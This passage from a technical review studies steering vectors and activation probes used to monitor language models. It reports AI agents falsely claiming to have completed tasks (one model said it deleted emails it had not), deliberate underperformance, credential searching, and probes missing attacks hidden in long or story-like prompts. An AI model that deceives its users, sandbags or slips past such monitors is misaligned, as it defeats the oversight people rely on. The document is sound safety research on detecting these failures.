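| Mistral-7B, refusal | Fails | Fails at 3 of 4 checkpoints | 0.12 |

Neither the difference of means nor regression is always the better method. On Mistral, the difference of means was also useless for detection, with an AUROC of 0.49, so an ordinary detection test would have caught the problem. Such a test would miss failures like Gemma-2's difference of means and Llama-3's regression direction for sycophancy, which detected the behaviour well and steered it but could not suppress it.

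The three-point rise on Gemma-2 may be noise. With 100 prompts in each condition and a refusal rate near 90%, the 95% interval for a change extends roughly eight points either way. A developer who wants to detect small effects needs several hundred prompts, which is still far fewer than a full evaluation uses.

### Choosing a direction to test

The researcher blames confounds such as prompt length and formality, which vary within each class and also shift the difference of means. To whiten the direction, the developer subtracts each class's mean, finds the direction $p$ along which the remaining activations vary most, removes $p$ from every activation, and recomputes the difference of means. If $p$ has length 1 and the developer removes nothing else, the cosine between the plain and whitened directions is

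$$\sqrt{1-(d^\top p)^2}$$

A cosine of 0.54 means that about 71% of the plain direction's squared length lay along $p$. On Mistral, the share was about 99%. Deleting the whitened direction from Gemma-2 lowered refusals by 17 points. Whitening removed some useful signal for refusal in Llama-3 and changed nothing for sycophancy.

The proposed rule uses the plain direction if the cosine is at least 0.80 and the whitened one otherwise. The developer then deletes the chosen direction at every token and computes a 95% confidence interval for the change in the behaviour's rate. The direction counts as usable if the whole interval lies on the expected side of zero, and otherwise the check raises an alarm. In 22 test cases, the procedure found all 17 usable directions and raised an alarm in the other five.

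The researcher fitted the cutoff to those same cases, and any value between 0.55 and 0.92 would have led to the same choices. The record also provides little evidence about forecasting, because the alarms come from the deletion test, which is itself the trial. The cosine only determines which of two directions to test, and a developer could test both by running one more trial.

A low cosine can also occur without a confound. If harmful prompts vary greatly in how harmful they are, $p$ may be harmfulness itself, and whitening would remove the signal the developer wants. Deleting the whitened direction would then probably have little effect, which would raise a false alarm because the plain direction was usable.

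Self-repair can also cause false alarms. Later layers rebuild the deleted information from other parts of the activation, so deleting a direction may change nothing even if the model relied on it. The opposite error is also possible, because a deletion can change behaviour by damaging the model in general. Deleting random directions as a control would help rule that out.

### Effects that change with training and strength

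To support the case for repeated checks, the researcher cites Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports that the effect of steering the same feature on behaviour often changed during post-training. Anthropic was trying to explain why some kinds of misaligned action became more common during post-training, and was not studying probes in deployment. It found that changes in how active the features were could not explain the increase. It also found no clear correlation between a feature's steering effect and the change in its activation level.

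The remark still suggests that a trial result from one checkpoint may not hold for the next. Activation levels would not have shown which features' effects had changed. The system card gives no rate for such changes, so a developer can't use it to decide how often to repeat a trial.

A trial should cover several steering strengths, because testing only one could mislead a developer about a feature's effect. In another experiment in the system card, Anthropic steered a feature for unsafe and risky code in a situation where the model tended to search for credentials. Steering against the feature reduced the searching, and the model did the task by ordinary means. Moderate steering toward the feature also reduced the searching, because the model refused more often. In some other settings, moderate steering toward the feature made the misaligned action more common, and refusals became the main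 response only at higher strengths.

### Forecasts from the first tokens

For ordinary steering, a developer can shorten the trial to a few tokens. Fan and colleagues tested this on 1.4 million steered answers covering 150 concepts. A language model labelled the answers as too weakly steered, successful or too strongly steered. On a sample of 600, its labels agreed well with those of human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.83.

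The forecast compares steered and unsteered activations on the same few tokens, so any difference between them comes from the steering. If $\tilde h$ is the steered activation and $h$ the unsteered one, the two most informative measurements are

$$\cos(\tilde h, v) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(\tilde h - h,\, v)$$

The first cosine measures how closely the steered activation points along the steering vector $v$. The second measures how much of the change still points along $v$ after later layers have processed it. Fan and colleagues compute these and other geometric features at four token positions and seven layers. They add measures of how the features change from token to token, along with the strength and length of the vector. A set of decision trees then makes a forecast from these inputs. The first two tokens account for over 75% of the trees' total feature importance.

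The macro-F1 on unseen concepts was about 0.7, compared with about 0.33 for random guessing. But strength and vector length alone are fairly predictive, as the results for difference-of-means steering show.

| Model | Familiar concepts: all features | Familiar: strength and length only | Unseen concepts: all features | Unseen: geometry only | Unseen: strength and length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
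| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

On Llama, the early tokens added almost nothing to the score for familiar concepts but raised it by 0.08 to 0.17 for unseen ones. On unseen concepts, geometry alone did as well as the full set of features, or slightly better. Forecasts for vectors made from probe weights were somewhat worse, at 0.65 to 0.69 on unseen concepts.

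The predictor is best at detecting oversteering, catching 87% to 93% of cases. It misclassified 20% to 37% of successful attempts as too weak, so it is better suited to ruling out strengths that break the text than to confirming that a particular strength works.

Fan and colleagues found that a predictor trained on one kind of vector worked to some extent on the other, but they did not test whether it transfers between models. Generating the labelled answers took about a day and a half on 15 graphics cards for each combination of model and vector type. If a new model needs its own training data, the forecast is worthwhile only for a developer who plans to steer many concepts.

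Larger models may also be harder to forecast from so little text. *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.3-70B was steered toward an irrelevant topic while answering a question, it sometimes corrected itself partway through and then kept to the question, even though the steering continued. A forecast from the first few tokens could miss such a recovery. Fan's study only tested models with at most three billion parameters, so we don't know how often these recoveries would make forecasts for larger models wrong.

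### Entropy and divergence

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, looked for warning signs in the model's token probabilities. One is the branching factor, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between:

$$B_t = \exp\Big(-\sum_y p_t(y)\log p_t(y)\Big)$$

$B_t$ is 4 when four tokens are equally likely and 1 when one token is certain. A fall toward 1 can mean that the text has become repetitive. A rise is ambiguous because steering may have made relevant words more likely or spread probability over nonsense.

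To tell these apart, they decode the steering vector into a distribution $q$ over tokens. They then check whether steering brings the decoded activation closer to it:

$$D_t = \mathrm{KL}(p_t^{(\ell)}\,\|\,q) - \mathrm{KL}(\hat p_t^{(\ell)}\,\|\,q)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $p_t^{(\ell)}$ and $\hat p_t^{(\ell)}$ are the distributions decoded at layer $\ell$ without and with steering. In one pair of runs that steered Gemma-2-9B toward Christianity, the branching factors were nearly identical, but the run with a clear shift toward $q$ scored 0.22 for steering quality and the run without one scored 0.11.

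Jafari and colleagues tested nine concepts on two Gemma-2 models, using 30-token continuations of "I think". A regression on these signals explained 47% of the variance in quality scores from one language-model judge and 54% from another. The two judges ranked outputs similarly, but their average scores were 0.22 and 0.40, so a developer can't use the same cutoff for both.

These signals are less of a forecast than they appear, because the researchers computed them over all 30 tokens of the output. The regression also used the steering strength, and the researchers did not compare it with a predictor that used only the strength. Part of $D_t$ may reflect strength too, since adding more of a vector at a layer brings the decoded activation closer to the decoded vector. The highest attention probability just after the steered layer is a simpler signal that may deserve a separate test, since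 it correlated at about 0.7 with the text's coherence. Later layers showed no comparable correlation.

### Predicting side effects before steering

A trial can show the intended effect and still miss side effects. Billa found that steering vectors caused less collateral damage relative to their effect for concepts whose answers the unembedding could decode from the model's layers. The correlation was 0.63 to 0.65 on three small models.

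Sparse autoencoders allow a more detailed forecast. These networks learn to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers often find that a feature responds to a recognisable topic or pattern. Researchers steer with a feature by adding its direction to the activation.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* measures two properties of 300 features in each of four models. Stability is how consistently a feature affects the output across contexts, measured as the average cosine between its effect on the output scores in one context and its mean effect over all contexts. Collateral spread is the number of features at a later layer that move by more than a small threshold.

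A linear regression combines predictors that require no steering. They describe how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is, how often the feature fires, which features fire with it, and how strongly its direction affects the output scores when decoded directly. To test the forecasts, the researcher picked new features that the regression ranked as clean or messy and steered with them on fresh text. In the table, an asterisk marks a significant difference, and the last column gives collateral per unit of effect.

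| Model | Correlation with stability | Correlation with collateral | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61, 0.54* | 3.49, 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88, 0.80* | 0.68, 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.17, 0.21 | 0.43, 0.45* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.28* |

The correlations were measured on features held out of the regression, and on every model they were stronger than those from firing frequency alone. The practical benefit was smaller, since choosing clean features on Llama reduced collateral by about a quarter but did not make the effect more stable. Stability was low for both groups on Llama and Gemma, so even a feature with a good forecast changed the output quite differently from one context to another.

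The best single predictor also varied by model. Collateral correlated most strongly with crowding on GPT-2 (0.47) and with the direct effect on output scores on Llama (0.46). On Gemma, the strongest correlation was between stability and the length of the vector that detects the feature (0.35). A developer therefore has to steer with a few hundred features and fit the regression again for each model. Even using a larger dictionary for the same Llama model changed which property improved.

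Features in crowded neighbourhoods may be easier to steer but have more side effects. Khan and colleagues found that refusal features in crowded neighbourhoods needed less strength to work, while on GPT-2, features in crowded neighbourhoods disturbed more of their neighbours. The two results come from different models, so this trade-off is still a guess.

These measurements concern changes inside the model, mainly at one steering strength. On GPT-2, steering clean features caused fewer side effects inside the model, but this advantage faded when the researcher doubled the strength. A count of moved features also can't show whether users would notice anything or whether the model would become less safe.

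### Side effects on other safety behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured side effects in the model's answers. They steered three models toward fewer hallucinations, less bias or more compliance with harmful requests, and tested each steered model on 17 datasets. These cover safety topics such as sycophancy, political views and moral judgement, as well as reasoning. Their entanglement score is the root-mean-square change over the datasets outside the steered area:

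$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\big(y_i^{\text{steered}} - y_i\big)^2}$$

where $P$ is the set of those datasets and $y_i$ is the unsteered model's score on dataset $i$. If one of 16 datasets falls by 40 points and the rest stay the same, $E$ is 10 points. It is also 10 if all 16 move by 10 points. Improvements count as much as losses, so the score measures disturbance and a developer still has to look at the individual results.

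Reasoning barely changed on any model, with entanglement below 2%, so a developer who checks only reasoning benchmarks would miss most of the side effects. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, and in moral and political judgement. Entanglement in the worst-affected area exceeded 10% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with around 5% on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B.

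The side effects also differ between models. Steering toward compliance with harmful requests made Llama much worse on explicit bias and moral judgement but hardly changed Qwen on either. Steering against hallucinations shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. The next table gives effectiveness divided by entanglement for affine concept editing, a method that deletes a direction and adds back a fixed amount of it.

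| Steering goal | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compliance with harmful requests | 5.96 | 7.72 | 9.40 |
| Fewer hallucinations | −0.96 | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| Less bias | 2.00 | 4.08 | 2.09 |

Entanglement can't be negative, so the ratio of −0.96 means steering made hallucination worse on Gemma. A method that does very little can still have a high ratio if its side effects are even smaller.

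Siu and colleagues also tested a filter to limit side effects. While choosing a direction, they compared the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions with and without steering, and rejected settings that changed them too much. This takes little compute because it requires one steered pass per prompt and no full answers. Without the filter, steering was often more effective, but entanglement more than doubled in many cases. The filter is therefore a useful predictor of side effects, but a coarse one, because considerable entanglement remained among the settings that passed.

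Another option is to steer only when the prompt resembles the target cases. This kept most of the intended effect with fewer side effects, except for bias, where the relevant prompts looked too much like ordinary ones. It was not reliable on every model. Conditional steering against hallucinations made Llama more biased and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

Within one family, small models were a reasonable guide to larger ones. On Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, social behaviours were consistently the most sensitive to steering toward harmful compliance, and the same method had the best ratio for bias at each size. Developers have to measure again for other families. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) offers a broader set of tests, with 15 metrics covering language quality, general ability, safety and reliability. It measures side effects over a range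 of steering strengths, which matters because a harmless strength may be close to a harmful one.

### Steering that passes ordinary safety tests

Even a direct test of the right behaviour can give false reassurance if the prompts are too easy. Goyal and Daumé (2026, *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*) steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. They then checked whether the models still refused harmful requests, both plain and with adversarial text meant to get past refusals. The examples used to build the steering vector included refusals of harmful requests, to help preserve that behaviour. The table gives scores before and after difference-of-means steering.

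| Model | Compliance with harmless requests | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

General knowledge, mathematics and fluency changed little. On Gemma, the score on the plain safety test improved, but safety under adversarial prompts fell by 16 points. Four other steering methods, including one designed to leave genuine refusals alone, also weakened safety under adversarial prompts on every model.

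Goyal and Daumé suggest that the loss of safety comes from overlap between the activations for harmless requests and those for harmful requests with adversarial text. The two groups lay close together in a two-dimensional projection, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region would also affect the disguised harmful ones. This is plausible, but the projection omits most of the activations' dimensions, and they did not test whether the amount of overlap predicts the loss of safety.

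The same pattern appeared when they steered models to trust the supplied text over their own knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B answered about as accurately as it had without steering when no text was supplied, but when the text was misleading, its accuracy fell from 46% to between 21% and 25%, depending on the method.

Their refusal results also allow a rough check of whether the plain safety test predicts adversarial losses. Across the 20 combinations of model and method, methods that lost more on plain harmful requests tended to lose more on adversarial ones (correlation about 0.39), especially on Llama-3.1-8B. But a line fitted to the 20 results gives an adversarial loss of about 15 points even for a method with no loss on the plain test.

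## Tests of probes on new data and updated models

A developer normally judges a probe by its score on held-out examples from the same source as its training data. After release, the probe has to work on prompts from other sources, and later on an updated model with different activations. Either change can make a probe that tested well unreliable.

### From one kind of deception to another

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on Gemma-2-9B. They paired each factual statement with an instruction to be honest and another to be deceptive, then fitted a logistic regression on the model's activations to distinguish the two cases. They tested the probes on ten datasets in which the model wrote its own honest and deceptive answers, for example under social pressure or while deliberately doing badly on a test.

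Across 2,000 probes trained with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token, the wording of the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. The layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In a repeat on Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

The standard pair, which asks the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had an average AUROC of 0.689 across the ten datasets. On one set of answers given under pressure, it scored 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. When the researchers picked the best pair using a few labelled examples from three of the datasets, the average rose only to 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the researchers used the test results to pick.

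Probes trained directly on each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the answers, although some of that information may have been specific to each dataset. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe for it.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for the part of the activation that carries over between datasets. They trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios. It scored 0.874 on one insider-trading dataset, 0.706 on a second, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They then split the training activations into their 100 main directions of variation and searched for the subset that worked best on each new dataset. With only 8 to 15 directions,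 a probe trained on the role-playing data scored 0.929 on the second insider-trading dataset and 0.832 on sandbagging.

That search needed labelled examples from the new dataset, which a developer often won't have. Selecting the directions with the largest weights in the original probe instead gave no better transfer than using the full activation. Selecting them with a language model, which read the examples at the two extremes of each direction and rated how general the contrast seemed, worked better. The 19 highest-rated directions closed 78% of the gap to the best subset on the insider-trading set, but only 25% on sandbagging. This method of choosing directions in advance is promising, but the evidence comes from one model and one training dataset.

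Data on real misbehaviour may also be scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes for spam and dishonesty on as few as one to ten positive examples. Compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negatives raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average. Generating one synthetic positive for every real one helped about as much as doubling the real data, but generating ten or twenty for every real one made the probes worse.

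The extra negatives were less helpful on new data. When the researchers tested their email-spam probes on text messages, AUROC was 0.012 higher with the extra negatives, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 3 percentage points lower. A developer with so few positives also has few to test a probe on. If a probe detects ten out of ten held-out cases, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence, even for cases of the same kind.

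### High AUROC, low detection

AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate. False-positive rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to that area. A probe that detects nothing at those rates can therefore still have an AUROC of 0.99, if it detects everything at higher rates. It would be useless to an operator who needs a false-positive rate below 1%.

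Something similar happened in a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks such as returning purchases or tidying an inbox. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent's report to the user with the log of what it had done. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported deleting all the requested email threads but had deleted none. The researchers ran the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations to detect false reports. The table below shows the share of deceptive runs that the probes caught at three false-positive rates.

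| Probe | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| False claims, omissions or evasions | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

Only 37 runs had false claims, so the 18.9% is seven runs, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 34%. Even the top of that range is far below what most people would expect from an AUROC of 0.979. The probe was applied to a model reading another model's transcript, and a probe on the agent that wrote the false report might do better or worse.

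The false-positive rates in the table are per turn, while the detection rates are per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would set off an alarm in $1-0.99^{16}$, or about 15%, of harmless runs. If they all fell in the same few runs, the share could be as low as 1%. Gao (2026) makes the general point in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the error rate for single readings doesn't determine the error rate for a whole task.

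Gao also set thresholds in advance for a 5% false-positive rate on two other benchmarks. A probe with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64.2% of positive cases on one benchmark, while a probe with a lower AUROC, 0.935, caught 71.9% on the other. In another test, only 23 independent harmless cases were available for setting the threshold, and Gao's procedure did not set one. This was sensible, because even if none of the 23 cases sets off an alarm, the false-positive rate could still be 12%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 harmless cases without a false alarm.

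Probes can perform much worse when the data are also unfamiliar. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five deception probes on data from outside their training distribution. Their AUROCs were between 0.57 and 0.72, and at a 1% false-positive rate they caught between 1.8% and 7.5% of deceptive cases, compared with 1% for random guessing.

### Google's probes for Gemini

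With deployment in mind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, as reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They set each threshold on short validation prompts, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They then tested the probes on other kinds of prompt, including harmful requests placed among up to a million tokens of ordinary code.

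| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using highest token scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |
| Probe that Google selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
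| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The classifiers miss between 8.6% and 13.7% of short attacks, but on long prompts they miss anywhere from none of the attacks to nearly all of them. A developer who had tested only short prompts could not have predicted this spread from the scores.

The design of the probes explains much of the difference. The linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a 100-token harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt gets only about 1/9,000 of the weight. Using the highest token score avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt has many more tokens that might score high by chance. One probe of this type flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. Kramár and colleagues chose this design after seeing the test results, so its figures may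 be slightly too good. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

Choosing between probes by their validation scores helped only a little. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, which reduced the weighted test error by a median of 0.003 compared with a typical version. Replacing the averaged linear probe with the best design reduced it by 0.039. The version with the best test result was often much better than the one with the lowest validation error.

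Training on long prompts also worked, but raised the training cost 22-fold. Sending uncertain cases to a language model cost less and also improved results. When the selected probe passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together made fewer weighted errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. Google says this work informed the probes it now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

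### Updates that damage a probe's ranking

A model update changes the activations even if the prompts stay the same. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then kept the probes fixed while updating the models in twelve ways. Five were forms of quantisation. The other seven used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices without changing the original weights. Six of these came from three adapters, one each for general instruction-following, refusal and the removal of personal information. Duan tested each adapter both as an add-on and merged into the weights. The seventh, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on a quantised model.

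Duan tested four probes that detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among safe ones that sound unsafe. Each was tested at six layers and with five random seeds. Three quantised versions of Gemma were unavailable, which left 2,520 measurements. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and a final AUROC below 0.70 as an operational failure.

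| Update | Measurements | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, aims to keep the model's outputs the same, and it seems to leave the relevant activations mostly unchanged too. Merging the adapter made almost no difference, so the damage came from fine-tuning's changes to the weights rather than from how the developer served the model.

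Big drops were also much more common for some probes than others. They affected 57% of measurements for the personal-information probe, 36% for the harmful-request probe, 21% for the high-stakes probe and 8% for the unsafe-request probe. This is partly because the probes started at different levels, with a median AUROC of 0.85 for the personal-information probe and 0.99 for the unsafe-request probe. Training the model on the behaviour a probe monitors does not always harm the probe. Refusal training barely affected the unsafe-request probe, while training on personal information did the most damage to the personal-information probe.

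Small changes in AUROC sometimes came with larger losses in recall at a low false-positive rate. For high-stakes situations, median AUROC fell by 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

### Forecasting which probes will degrade

Duan's advance predictor uses several standard machine-learning methods to forecast the change in a probe's AUROC. The inputs include the type of update, the type of probe, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, the distance between the two classes' average activations, and the spread within each class. The table gives rank correlations between the forecast and actual changes on held-out data.

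| Held out from training | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One type of probe | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The result for unseen families is encouraging because the predictor had to rank kinds of updates it had not been trained on. But most of its performance came from basic information about the model, probe, update and layer. In a separate comparison, that information alone gave a correlation of 0.669, and adding every measurement of accuracy and activations raised it only to 0.703.

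A developer can still save work with such a ranking. With time to recheck only 30% of the probes, they find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops by following the predictor than by using the comparison methods.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found no clear relationship between how far a concept's direction rotates and how much a probe's performance suffers. In distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, the safety direction had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, yet the original probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010. A probe can tolerate a large rotation if the rotation is toward directions that carry little noise. Measuring the angle also requires activations from the updated model, and a developer who has those can test the probe directly with little more effort.

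### Updates that move the false-positive rate

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured what happens when an operator sets a threshold before an update and keeps it afterward. Duan's criteria don't test this because they all concern AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Duan also measured recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but those measurements don't show how an unchanged threshold performs after the update.

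They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts on open models with up to nine billion parameters and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a publicly released successor and kept the same probe and threshold. They tested 18 combinations of update and dataset, and repeated each measurement with 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, because a 1% threshold depends on only a few of those prompts. The table shows five of the 18 combinations.

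| Update | False-positive rate, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base → instruct | 17.4 times | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base → instruct | 6.8 times | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 times | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.055 times | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
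| OLMo-2-7B, two stages of post-training | 1.05 times | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The 17.4 is an average of the ratios from each split, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages. On a separate set of 250 safe prompts written to sound dangerous, a probe at a nearby layer of the same model flagged 5% before the update and 48% after. AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 cases, and Duan's criteria flagged none of them.

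The Mistral update in the fourth row caused the opposite failure. The probe raised fewer false alarms but caught only half as many harmful prompts, and an operator might easily have mistaken the drop in alarms for an improvement. Only one of the 18 cases failed this way, so the study can't show how common such failures are.

Overall, the false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 cases and fell by at least half in one. Nine of these 11 failures involved base models or updates from them. Shire and Kim can't tell whether the type of update explains this, because they also used different prompt formats for the models. A looser threshold, with a target false-positive rate of 5%, reduced the failures to six of the 18 cases.

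### Why AUROC misses a shift in scores

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If an update adds a constant $c$ to every score, the false-positive rate becomes

$$1-\Phi(2.33-c)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $c = 1$, this is $1-\Phi(1.33)$, or 9.2%. AUROC depends only on how often a harmful prompt's score $s^+$ exceeds a harmless prompt's score $s^-$, and adding the same constant to both changes nothing:

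$$P(s^+ + c > s^- + c) = P(s^+ > s^-)$$

If harmful prompts have scores with mean 3 and the same standard deviation, the results are as follows.

| Shift in every score | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |

The top two rows closely match the second Mistral update, where detection fell from 74% to 37%. In this simple model, the rise to 15.12% in the first Mistral update would take a shift of 1.3 standard deviations.

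Shifts of this size can occur even when the activations move almost at right angles to the probe's direction. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Safety training shifted the average activation for harmless prompts far enough to raise the probe's scores considerably, although the cosine between the shift and the probe's direction was only about 0.04. For Alpaca, the cosine was about −0.002. Averaged over layers, the logarithmic error in the false-positive rate was more than five times as large after safety training as after Alpaca training.

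This suggests that safety training can push harmless prompts towards the harmful side of a probe, though Shire and Kim trained only one version on each dataset at each length. The errors were largest after just 25 steps, so a developer can't assume that the threshold will still work after a brief fine-tune.

Overall similarity between the old and new activations is also a poor indicator of problems. In the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, the false-positive rate tripled even though CKA, a standard similarity measure with a maximum of 1, was at least 0.993 at every layer tested. Duan's favourable results for quantisation likewise concern only AUROC, and Shire and Kim did not test quantised models, so a developer should check the threshold after quantisation too.

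Probe AUROC also fell much less on Shire and Kim's fine-tuned models than on Duan's, with a median drop of about 0.009 compared with 0.037. Shire and Kim could not explain the difference. One possible reason is that Duan's probes read only the last token, while theirs averaged over many tokens. When Shire and Kim switched to the last token, AUROC in one case fell by 0.048, although that test also changed the layer.

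### Checking the threshold without new labels

A change in the average score does not fully explain the results, because updates also change how widely scores spread. Shire and Kim's two-moment model takes both into account. It maps each old score $x$ to

$$\tilde x = \mu_1 + (x-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of harmless prompts' scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the same quantities afterwards. The share of mapped scores above the old threshold gives the expected false-positive rate.

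The researchers recorded their predictions in advance and then tested this on 63 combinations of update and layer. The model matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of them, but in many the rate had hardly changed. In the 22 combinations with a larger change, the model matched it in 77%, compared with 41% for a model that only shifted the mean. The more accurate model uses the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates, so it can explain the change only after the update.

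For a practical check, the developer needs the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold $T$, but no new labels. The developer runs them through the updated model, computes the new mean and standard deviation, and compares two normal tails:

$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

The check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, with $T$ at 2.33. The new tail is $1-\Phi(1.525)$, or 6.4%, so $G$ is about 6.4. If the standard deviation had stayed at 1, $G$ would be about 3.4. The developer measures $G$ after getting the updated model but before releasing it to users, so the check can still prevent a bad release unless someone has built the update to evade it.

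Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, using different prompts to measure the true false-positive rate. They counted a combination as damaged if the rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. The table compares the check with three alternatives.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ratio $G$ | 91.8% | 89.8% |
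| Direct count of prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |

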